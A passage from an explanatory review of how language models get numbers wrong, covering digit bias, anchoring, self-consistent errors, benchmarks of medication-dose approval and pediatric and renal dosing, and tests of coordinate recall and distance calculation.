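Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the information at the current position. To find out which was responsible, Shao and colleagues scored the output of each part for every digit:

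selectivity for a digit = sum of the ranks of all ten digits / rank of that digit

A digit's rank is its place among all the tokens in the vocabulary. If the ten digits' ranks add up to 200 and the digit 1 ranks second, its selectivity is 100. The scores of the running list resembled those of the attention part in the middle layers and those of the feed-forward network in the late layers, where the preference for 1 emerges.

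Each of the many neurons in a feed-forward network adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the running list, in proportion to how active the neuron is. The same score shows which digits that pattern favors. Total selectivity for each digit across all the neurons had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit's frequency in the training text. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only ten digits, and any two lists that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly.

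Finally, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons most selective for the digit 1 in four models, but only while the models were writing digits. They tested each model on four tasks. The share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations of model and task, with the largest drop for Mistral-7B on roots, from 21.6% to 10.7%. Between 0.2% and 5.1% of all answers changed from wrong to right.

Other answers changed from right to wrong, however, so accuracy hardly improved. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points, with an average gain of less than 0.2. (A table in the appendix gives slightly different figures for the same experiment, and four of the 16 changes have the opposite sign.)

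Some of the corrections fit the theory well. For example, a model that had miscopied 14100 as 14110 copied it correctly with the neurons turned off. But almost any disturbance to a model will correct a few wrong answers, and Shao and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. They also don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the preference, which would require training models on different text.

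Nobody seems to have repeated the test on larger or newer models. The closest study, *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), asked small Qwen3 models to pick any number between 1 and 40. Switching off a single neuron in Qwen3-4B raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%, while none of 100 random neurons raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.3 points. A single neuron can therefore strongly affect which number a model writes. But the question has no wrong answer, and the search found no single neuron that met its criteria in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B.

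Even if the preference for 1 turns out to be widespread, it won't help much in checking a number. Auditors look for invented accounts by checking for departures from Benford's law, under which 1 is the most common first digit. True distances and populations also start with 1 most often, so an excess of 1s among a model's errors would be hard to notice.

### Round numbers and numbers in the prompt

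Rounding usually causes much smaller errors. Rounding to one significant figure changes a number by at most a third, and rounding to two changes it by less than 5%. A model may round almost every number it gives, though. In *One Size Fits None*, all of the portfolio shares that GPT-4o recommended were multiples of 5, and 96% still were when it used web search. A plausibility check won't catch rounding, but rounding matters only when the tolerance is tight.

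A number in the prompt can have a larger effect. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measures it by asking the same question with a high and a low number, or anchor:

anchoring index = ln(estimate with high anchor / estimate with low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates differ by the same factor as the anchors. The test used 50 factual questions, with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low.

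When the prompt described the anchor as the output of a random number generator, the average index was −0.03 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so both models practically ignored it. When the prompt attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source", the index rose to about 0.43 and 0.49. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so at these index values the estimates given with the high anchor were typically 1.4 to 1.5 times those given with the low one. Trusting a source described as reliable can be sensible, but a user who pastes in a wrong figure from a website may get an estimate biased toward it.

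Anchoring also depends on what the model knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general knowledge, but 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities. Repeating the anchor is arguably rational when the model has no other information. In 3% to 4% of the invented cases, the model rejected a tiny anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. These answers don't show up in the median, so Bose reports them separately.

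Some older, smaller models respond even to plainly irrelevant numbers. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a slot-machine result before 100 multiple-choice questions with numerical answers. Estimates from four Qwen and Llama models moved toward that number by 2% to 20% of the range of options. The paper also cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when confidently wrong and gave way when right but unsure, so an answer that doesn't move is a sign of confidence, not necessarily of accuracy.

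The size of the anchoring effect varies widely between models and tests. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted errors in a text after the prompt had suggested a count. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed the suggestion closely, while two Gemini models mostly ignored it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring test in 2,430 variations of model, wording and method, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A single figure for anchoring therefore means little unless the model, wording and method are also given. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning helped most among the remedies tested, but none removed the effect.

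An anchored answer is close to the number the user supplied, so comparing the two does not test whether the answer is right. Asking again in a new conversation that leaves the number out is a better check.

### Why repeated sampling misses systematic errors

Asking the same question many times did little to reduce the error in Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, because all the answers shared most of it. Suppose each answer has a log error of b + e, where b is the shared part and e varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of σ. The average log error of n independent answers then has an expected square of

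b² + σ²/n.

Averaging more answers reduces only the second term. If b is 0 and σ is 0.3, a single answer is typically off by a factor of two, but averaging the logs of 25 answers reduces the typical error to about 15%. If the model always writes milligrams as grams, b is 3, and 25 answers will agree closely and still be off by a factor of 1,000. Random slips in arithmetic belong to e, while a false memory, a habitual unit mistake or an anchor that stays in the prompt belongs mostly to b.

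Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often this defeats error detection on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if a model repeated it in 15 further samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method based on agreement between samples scored a right answer above a wrong one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than chance. This is expected, because self-consistent errors by definition never vary across the samples, while right answers sometimes do. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones.

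Reasoning can make a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On a set of math problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model were identical rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning. This chance rose in all ten comparisons, and the pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems the model got wrong in both modes.

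Rewriting the question between attempts may not help either. Atta-Duncan gave models three versions of each problem, with the quantities written as decimals, as fractions or in other units. The answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but only one disagreement exposed a real error. The models made very few errors on these problems, so there were few to find.

A second model may be more useful. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Agreement between models may be less reassuring for estimates, since Fortuna and Bertalanič found that different models' estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

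## Medication doses

A rough sense of scale is enough to spot many wrong numbers, but often not wrong doses. Whether 1,000 mg is too much can depend on who takes it and whether they take it at noon or 3 p.m.

The answer to a question about a dose depends on the drug, the strength of each tablet, the most a person may take at once, the interval between doses and the 24-hour limit. For many drugs it also depends on the patient's age, weight and kidney function. US labels give these limits for adults who take three common painkillers:

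| Product | Single dose | Interval | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (325 mg acetaminophen) | 2 tablets (650 mg) | 4–6 hours | 10 tablets (3,250 mg) |
| Tylenol Extra Strength (500 mg acetaminophen) | 2 caplets (1,000 mg) | 6 hours | 6 caplets (3,000 mg) |
| Advil (200 mg ibuprofen) | 1 tablet, or 2 if one doesn't work | 4–6 hours | 6 tablets (1,200 mg) |

All the limits apply at once. Suppose someone takes two Extra Strength caplets at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., and wants two more at 2 a.m. The dose size is within the limit and six hours have passed, but the new dose would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg, which is 1,000 mg over the limit. The next dose has to wait until 8 a.m. A model could give every figure in the table correctly and still approve the 2 a.m. dose if it checked only the interval.

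### Approving doses that the label prohibits

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can apply such limits. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol). Public Reddit posts supplied 145 of them and medical datasets 77, and the researchers wrote the other eight. Two people classified every question using the official drug labels, and they agreed on 222. The correct answer is YES for 74 questions about permitted doses and NO for 114 about prohibited ones. It is AMBIGUOUS for the other 42, which leave out a decisive fact, such as the time of the last dose, or require clinical judgment.

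One Reddit user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this with a confidence of 9 out of 10, on the grounds that 4,000 mg a day is within the usual maximum. Checking each limit separately gives a different result:

| Check | Proposed | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 2,000 mg | 1,000 mg | Too much |
| Interval | About 12 hours | 6 hours | Fine |
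| 24-hour total | 4,000 mg | 4,000 mg | Fine |

The general limit for acetaminophen is 4,000 mg, but the Extra Strength label sets it at 3,000 mg, so the total is too high for that product as well. GPT-4o-mini failed to apply a limit it had learned. When another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, it replied that a single dose is typically 1,000 mg and rejected the plan, again with a confidence of 9 out of 10.

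Each of the eight models answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as final. The false approval rate is the share of NO questions that a model answered with YES:

| Model | Accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognized | Consistency | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 82.9% | 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 86.0% | 0.237 |
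| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 90.6% | 0.292 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 85.1% | 0.405 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 0.325 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 92.6% | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 93.6% | 0.346 |

The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, but their false approval rates varied far more, from 14.0% to 60.5%. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were about equally accurate, but Qwen approved 16 of the 114 prohibited doses, while GPT-4o-mini approved 55.

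A model can also keep its false approval rate low by calling prohibited doses ambiguous instead of rejecting them. GPT-5.6-terra approved only 15% of the prohibited doses, but it rejected 48% and called nearly all the rest ambiguous. A program that always answered NO would never approve a prohibited dose, and its accuracy of 49.6% would equal Llama-3-8B's and exceed Mistral-7B's.

A user who reads a YES needs to know what share of YES answers are wrong, which differs from the false approval rate. GPT-5.6-terra correctly approved 38 permitted doses and wrongly approved 17 prohibited ones, so at least 31% of its approvals were wrong, about twice its false approval rate. For Mistral-7B, the share was at least 51%. Prohibited doses make up half of DoseBench, and these shares would be lower in a set with a smaller proportion of them. The false approval rate also doesn't reflect the size of an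 error, so approving a dose taken an hour early counts the same as approving twice the permitted amount.

### Steady answers and high confidence

Consistency is the share of a model's five answers that match its most common one. It ranged from 80.5% to 93.6% and was 25 to 40 points higher than accuracy for every model. With three options, at least two of five answers must match, so consistency can't fall below 40% and the two scales differ somewhat. Even so, the most consistent model, GPT-5.6-terra, was right only 54.8% of the time. As with the estimation questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, repeating a question that a model got wrong mostly produces the same wrong answer.

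Stated confidence also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged 92% when it was right and 86% when it was wrong. Its overall confidence was about 90% but its accuracy was 55%, and this 35-point gap accounts for practically all of its ECE of 0.346. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence averaged about 60% for right and wrong answers alike. That was only about 6 points above its accuracy, but its ECE was still 0.313, so it must have been far too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others.

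Kousar and colleagues also measured the token probabilities that the five open models gave to the letters for the three answers (A, B and C). The ECE for these probabilities ranged from 0.331 to 0.450 and was higher than the ECE for stated confidence in all five models. But the letters came from a separate prompt that left no room for an explanation, so the comparison is somewhat biased against token probabilities.

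### A checklist and a sheet of facts

Better prompts might seem an easy remedy. Kousar and colleagues tried a checklist that told the model to check the drug's strength, the proposed dose, earlier doses, elapsed time, the 24-hour total and missing information. They also tried a sheet of facts from the drug labels, and both together. The two newest models responded like this:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognized |
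|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Standard | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Standard | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

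The checklist reduced false approvals for all eight models, by a median of 9 points, but it also reduced accuracy for four of them. GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving prohibited doses altogether, but its accuracy was 30.9%, lower than the 32.2% that always answering YES would score. It correctly answered 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions but only 31 of the other 188, so it was probably calling most questions ambiguous, which is safe but not very useful to someone asking about a dose.

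The fact sheet raised accuracy for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points. False approvals fell for three models, rose for three and stayed the same for two, including GPT-5.6-terra, so a lack of knowledge about the limits can't have been the main problem. Six models also got worse at noticing when a question lacked information, perhaps because a complete set of rules makes such a question look answerable. With both additions, false approvals fell for seven models and accuracy rose for seven, though five still recognized fewer ambiguous questions than with the standard prompt.

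Since the rules are explicit, ordinary software could also make the decision. Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple checker that finds the drug, dose and times by matching text patterns, then applies the limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions (16.5%), mainly because it couldn't work out the timing from the way people write, and it got 13 of those 38 right. This is a weak test of rule-based dosing, though. According to the published outline, the checker tests the interval and the 24-hour total but not the single dose, and it usually assumes the next dose will be the recommended one. It can therefore miss an oversized dose, as GPT-4o-mini did.

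DoseBench covers only two drugs and uses only US labels for adults. A correct YES means a dose follows the label, but the dose could still be unsafe for the person taking it. Most of the models are small, and six of the eight date from 2024. Kousar and colleagues ran the two newest with reasoning switched off, and their prompt allowed only a sentence or two of explanation. Adding up doses over a moving 24-hour window takes several steps, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better with reasoning on. Models answer DoseBench questions with a decision instead of a number, so the results can't show how far off a dose would be if the model had to name one.

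### When the right answer is missing

Models also fail to notice missing information in questions that aren't about painkillers. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, covering medicine in general. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model that chose any of the three remaining options was wrong.

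GPT-5 chose the new option only 19.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell to 69%, from 81% on the original questions. The study's unsafe confident error rate, the share of all questions that a model gets wrong with a confidence above 80%, was 0.186 for GPT-5, 0.428 for GPT-4o, 0.760 for Mistral-7B and 0.828 for Llama-3-8B. (The Llama figure is inconsistent with another column, which gives its share of wrong answers of any kind as 0.798.) More than three quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or less, while nearly all of Mistral's came with a confidence above 80%.

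The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse than they are. The questions still contained enough information to answer them, but the correct answer was missing from the list. A model able to produce the correct answer could reasonably have rejected "insufficient information" as false and picked the closest of the other three options.

Newer models did better in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which removed the right option from 100 medical questions and invited the models to abstain. The models, which included GPT-5.5, still chose a wrong option about 10% to 20% of the time. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) used general questions, many of them unrelated to medicine, and told its models that there might be no valid option and that a wrong choice would lose them a point. They still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases.

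### Doses by weight

Children's doses are usually calculated from body weight. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 nurses and three models on nine calculations. In one, a child weighing 10 kg needs 10 mg/kg of a painkiller, and the bottle contains 1.25 g in every 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and the liquid contains 250 mg per ml, so the correct volume is 0.4 ml. Misplacing the decimal point by one place would give 4 ml, ten times the correct dose.

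The nurses averaged 93.1%. GPT-4o and a Claude model (the paper gives its version as both 3.0 and 3.5) got all nine questions right, and Llama 3 8B got six. Nine questions are too few to show that a model is safe, since a model that gets 28% of such calculations wrong would have about a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score. But the strongest current models also made few errors in much larger tests. In Nusrat's 600 radiation-dose calculations, the best four scored between 99.3% and 100%.

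Catching someone else's mistake is a different skill from calculating correctly. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, from December 2025, tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini could find errors in 60 pediatric prescriptions, in two languages. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60. GPT-4o, which had answered all nine of the nurses' questions correctly, scored 76.7% in English. Nusrat found a similar gap in a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which applied a distance correction properly in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 results from a colleague who had left it out.

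Levin and colleagues' test also gives the model every figure it needs. In practice, clinicians often have to know which rule applies. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes the same gap between recalling a formula and applying it to a patient's notes in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation.

Too much local anesthetic can cause seizures or stop the heart. The simple rule for the maximum dose multiplies the patient's weight by a limit in milligrams per kilogram. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, Fubini and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule, which caps the weight at 70 kg and often replaces it with an ideal weight calculated from height. The rule then cuts the dose by 20% for one risk factor, such as pregnancy, poor kidney function or an age of 70 or more, and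 by 30% for two or more.

An invented patient weighs 80 kg, has an ideal weight of 75 kg, is 72 years old and has poor kidney function. For a drug with a limit of 3 mg/kg, the simple rule allows 3 × 80 = 240 mg, and the strict rule allows 3 × 70 × 0.7 = 147 mg.

Suppan and colleagues described ten patients to three chatbots in June 2024 and asked for the maximum safe dose. By the strict rule, ChatGPT's answer was too high in nine of ten cases, and in those nine it exceeded the limit by an average of 198%. Copilot's was too high in six of the nine cases it answered. Gemini mostly declined to give a number and recommended asking a specialist. Mixtures of two anesthetics caused the worst errors. For one mixture, the maximum dose of lidocaine was 40 mg, and both ChatGPT and Copilot gave 270 mg.

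ChatGPT's dose was too high in nine of ten cases by the strict rule, but in four by the simple rule with actual weight, which is more common in practice. The strict rule comes from a dose calculator that the researchers described in earlier work. Their count also treats every low answer as safe, including Copilot's answer of 33.75 mg where 123.75 mg was allowed. A dose that low might leave a patient in pain during surgery. These models are also more than two years old.

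### Doses for patients with poor kidney function

The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a standard dose can build up to a toxic level when they fail. But a machine that filters the blood may remove an antibiotic so fast that the patient needs more of it. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, put three such cases, one adult and two children, to the versions of six chatbots that were available between July and September 2025, mostly the free ones. Six investigators entered every case into every chatbot. Each investigator also asked one chatbot about the same cases three times, to see how much the daily dose varied:

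| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Answers that admitted uncertainty | Average variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude | 69% | 100% | 108% |
| Copilot | 69% | 6% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 33% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 0% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 33% | 248% |

The variation is the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose, divided by the lowest. It reached as much as 1,000%, meaning the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. The answers from OpenEvidence, which specializes in medical literature, varied least and best matched the published evidence.

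The chatbots admitted uncertainty in only 37% of their answers, and those admissions didn't help much. Claude expressed doubt in every answer, good or bad, and agreed with the literature no more often than Copilot, which almost never expressed doubt. A doctor can't use a warning that appears on every answer to decide which dose to look up, and a constant confidence score has the same problem.

In one answer, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of the antibiotic meropenem a day, as a continuous infusion, for a 10 kg child, and stated that this equals 13 to 17 mg per kg per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7, so the hourly figure was ten times too high. The literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg a day for this child, so the daily figure was less than half of what the child needed. But a nurse who set the pump by the hourly figure would give 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, about three times too much.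 The answer also contained correct equations, which Hambrick and colleagues worry would make it look convincing to a hurried reader.

These percentages are only a rough guide, since they come from three cases. The researchers also had to agree among themselves on the right answers, because experts dose such patients differently.

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) tested four chatbots on the medication lists of 100 real geriatric patients. In October 2024, the researchers asked each chatbot in English and German whether any dose should change given the patient's kidney function, then repeated the questions eight days later, for a total of 1,600 answers. They scored each answer on criteria including completeness, sources and correct dosing. For ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite, a chatbot for research literature, scores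 fell as kidney function got worse, though the correlations were weak to moderate. Potential harm also rose for these three, so their answers tended to be worst for the patients who most needed an adjustment.

Barbonus and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers' overall scores at the two times, and describe the answers as highly reproducible. This seems to contradict Hambrick and colleagues, but the Barbonus study did not compare doses, and two answers can earn the same score while recommending different amounts. Its patients also had more ordinary problems, since only eight had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure.

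### How often clinicians get doses wrong

People make dosing errors too, but their published error rates vary widely. *Medication prescribing errors in a pediatric inpatient tertiary care setting* counted 1,333 errors in 2,380 orders at a hospital in Saudi Arabia, or 56%, while a study it cites found about 5 errors per 1,000 orders at two large American children's hospitals. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because some studies count a missing weight or signature as an error. Error rates are easier to interpret when they include only wrong doses. *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* found wrong doses in 15.3% of 1,762 chemotherapy orders at a Mexican hospital, with 8.6% too low and 6.6% too high.

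Clinicians do worse under pressure. In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, nurses prepared infusions during a simulated resuscitation of a child. They got 14 of 20 doses wrong with their usual methods, and the largest overdose was more than 50 times the prescribed amount. They got none of 20 wrong with an app that did the calculation.

People are also known to make tenfold errors. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit. Six involved a decimal point, and five of those produced ten times the intended infusion rate, as when someone programmed a pump for 0.3 ml an hour instead of 0.03. Confusing two strengths of a drug can cause the same error. According to *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*, a 2012 review, a child in cardiac arrest needs either 0.01 ml/kg of 1:1,000 adrenaline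 or 0.1 ml/kg of 1:10,000 adrenaline, depending on how it is given. Both contain the same amount of the drug, but giving the larger volume of the stronger solution delivers ten times the intended dose.

None of these rates can be compared directly with DoseBench's. Hospital studies count routine orders, most of them presumably simple, while the chatbot studies mostly chose difficult cases. Levin and colleagues gave nurses and models the same questions, but used only nine questions. Hospitals also have pharmacists, second signatures and pumps with built-in limits to catch errors, whereas a person asking a chatbot about Tylenol at 2 a.m. usually has no such checks.

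Published reports of patients harmed by a wrong dose from a chatbot are hard to find. The best-known case of harm involved the wrong substance. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, cited in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*) describes a man with bromide poisoning who was hospitalized with psychosis after consulting ChatGPT about cutting out table salt. The lack of dose cases is only weak evidence of safety, because an acetaminophen overdose looks the same in the emergency room whoever suggested the dose, and the chatbot will appear in the record only if someone asks.

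## Distances and coordinates

The straight-line distance between two cities is the same for everyone, unlike the right dose, which varies from patient to patient. A model may have memorized the distance if it appears often in the training text. Otherwise, the model has to compute it from the cities' locations, and it can get either the locations or the calculation wrong.

The usual method for the second step is the haversine formula, which treats the Earth as a sphere with a radius R of 6,371 km. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, then

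h = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)
distance = 2R × arcsin(√h)

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a test of how well models handle coordinates, includes a pair of points in Brazil, one at latitude −2.13 and longitude −47.56, the other at −22.63 and −47.05. The latitudes differ by 20.50° and the longitudes by 0.51°, so the haversine formula gives h = 0.03166 + 0.00002 = 0.03168. The arcsine of its square root is 0.17895, and multiplying by 2 × 6,371 km gives 2,280 km. The Earth is slightly flattened, so this distance can be off by up to about 0.5%, or 11 km.

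An error in a remembered coordinate passes into the distance according to its direction. If a model puts one place e kilometers from its true position, and e is small compared with the distance, then

change in distance ≈ e × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the displacement and the line joining the two places. Moving the southern point in Brazil 0.1° further south adds 11 km. Moving it 0.1° east shifts it by 10 km on the ground but changes the distance by only 0.3 km, because the line runs almost due south.

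If the model misplaces both points in random directions, by e₁ and e₂, the typical error in the distance is √((e₁² + e₂²)/2). Two 20 km errors therefore produce a typical distance error of 20 km, which is less than 1% of 2,280 km but 20% of 100 km. A model that locates places imprecisely can therefore be good at long distances and bad at short ones. Errors in the same direction largely cancel, so a model that puts two neighboring towns 20 km too far north will still get the distance between them about right.

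### Remembering places and computing distances

Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, tested memory and reasoning separately in three open models, using 1,000 places described on Wikipedia. When a model received only a place's name and country, its answer was off by 215 to 333 km on average. When it received the coordinates of other places and a description of where the place lay in relation to them, the average error was 36 to 92 km. A few very large errors can inflate such averages, and many of the places are obscure. But if a model misplaced both ends of the Brazilian line by 215 km, its figure for the distance between them would typically be off by 9%.

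GPSBench, from February 2026, is much larger, with 57,800 questions in 17 tasks. Nine tasks require only calculation from given coordinates, and the other eight also require knowledge of the world. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models without tools, on 1,020 questions per task. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 99.9% on distances between given coordinates, and the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, scored 68.2%.

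For numerical tasks, the score is 100% minus the average percentage error. A score of 99.9% means answers were off by 0.1% on average, or about 2 km in 2,280. The paper's appendix also lists a tolerance of 5% for distances, or 5 km if that is larger. If the grader used this tolerance instead, 99.9% means nearly every answer fell within it, which is a much weaker result. Either way, the strongest models could do the calculation.

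The models did far worse at connecting coordinates with places. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly named the city at a given coordinate 23.0% of the time, and the average was 7.3%. (One table gives GPT-5.1 a score of 2.5% and GPT-5-mini 12.9%, but another swaps the two scores.) The models identified the right country 59% to 97% of the time, so they can usually locate a coordinate roughly. The scoring is harsh, since a model that names the next town gets no credit, even if the coordinate lies near the boundary.

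In a smaller test that comes closer to what a distance question requires, Truong and colleagues gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. They accepted errors of up to 0.1°, which is 11 km at the equator. The best model answered correctly 12.4% of the time. Part of the difficulty was that some cities share a name. One question was about a San Diego at latitude 10.3, which can't be the one in California.

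So recall was usually the weak step for these models. But none of the 17 tasks involves finding the distance between two places given only their names, and a model might recall the distance between two big cities better than it recalls their coordinates.

### Well-known places and regional gaps

When models get a location wrong, they often substitute a better-known place. Given the coordinates of Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a larger city 50 km away. In another task it took Rye to be the town in England, when the intended place was Rye in Australia. The first mistake would add an error of at most about 50 km to a distance estimate, while the second can add thousands of kilometres.

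*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found the same tendency with photos taken in South Korea, where most of the models' wrong guesses were in Seoul. Guessing the most prominent place is sensible when a model doesn't know the location, but the answer gives no sign that it is a guess.

Models also identify places more accurately in some regions than in others. In GPSBench, they named the right city for 14.7% of coordinates in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but only 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Scores for calculating distances from given coordinates showed no such pattern, ranging from 74.6% in Oceania to 83.3% in the Middle East. These regional scores must have been calculated differently from the overall average of 90.6%, because all ten are below it. Truong and colleagues conclude that the gap in city identification comes from uneven training data, which fits the distance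 results, since the distance formula is the same everywhere.

*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) also found regional differences when models reconstructed travel routes. Several models did up to 50% worse in Africa than in North America. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4.1's unusually good results in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan. A distance between two small towns in Nigeria or Bangladesh therefore probably deserves less trust than one between two small towns in Ohio, even if the model gives both to the kilometer.

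### Is polygon area really unsolved?

Truong and colleagues list finding the area of a polygon among the unsolved tasks, with an average score of 11.0%. The answer key needs checking before anyone relies on that score, because the sample answer in the paper's overview is wrong. It gives 30,829 km² for a triangle with corners in East Africa, India and China, which covers about 850,000 km² on a sphere, nearly 28 times as much.

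The error seems to be only a misprint. The appendix gives the same area for a different triangle, with two corners in Morocco and one in Tunisia, and the area is correct for that triangle. The corners given in the overview come from a question in another task. A second reference value, 371,518 km² for four places in eastern Australia, is also about right.

The key may still contain errors. The published formula divides a polygon into triangles and adds their areas, which overstates the total if the polygon has a dent, because some triangles then lie partly outside it and the formula should subtract their areas. The error doesn't affect triangles or other shapes without dents.

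A task on compass directions looks more doubtful. Its answer key gives "West" as the direction from a point in Kenya to one in Portugal, although the initial bearing is 321°, which is closer to north than to west. The key may be why GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% at computing bearings but only 70.7% at choosing a compass direction, which should be easier.

For areas, the bigger problem is the score, which is based on average percentage error. On the Australian question GPT-4.1 answered 2,200,000 km², 5.9 times the correct area and an error of 492%. If a model got four areas exactly right and made one such error, its average error would be 98% and its score 2%. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.0%, probably because large overestimates pushed their average error past 100%, so a zero doesn't show that a model got every area wrong. The median error would have been more informative.

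The related task of finding a point partway along a route also had a low average score, 16.1%, perhaps partly because the tolerance is tight. GPT-4.1 put the midpoint of a 4,200 km route about 8 km from the correct point, which counts as a miss because the limit is 0.01°, or about 1 km.

Truong and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning, although calculating an area takes many steps. The results show that models from 2025 couldn't reliably calculate areas that way. They are little evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 can do it.

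### Street level

Within a town, an error of a few hundred meters can make a distance useless. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana. Seventy of them, ten for each of seven operations, name their places directly and ask for things like the coordinates of a gym, the cycling distance from an education center to a church, or the five supermarkets nearest to a school. The other 12 use nicknames and vague phrases, such as "a short bike ride".

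A coordinate counts as right if it is within 50 m of the true one. A route's length has to be within 1% or 1 m of the true length, and a compass direction has to match one of eight labels exactly. Questions whose answer is a list of places allow partial credit.

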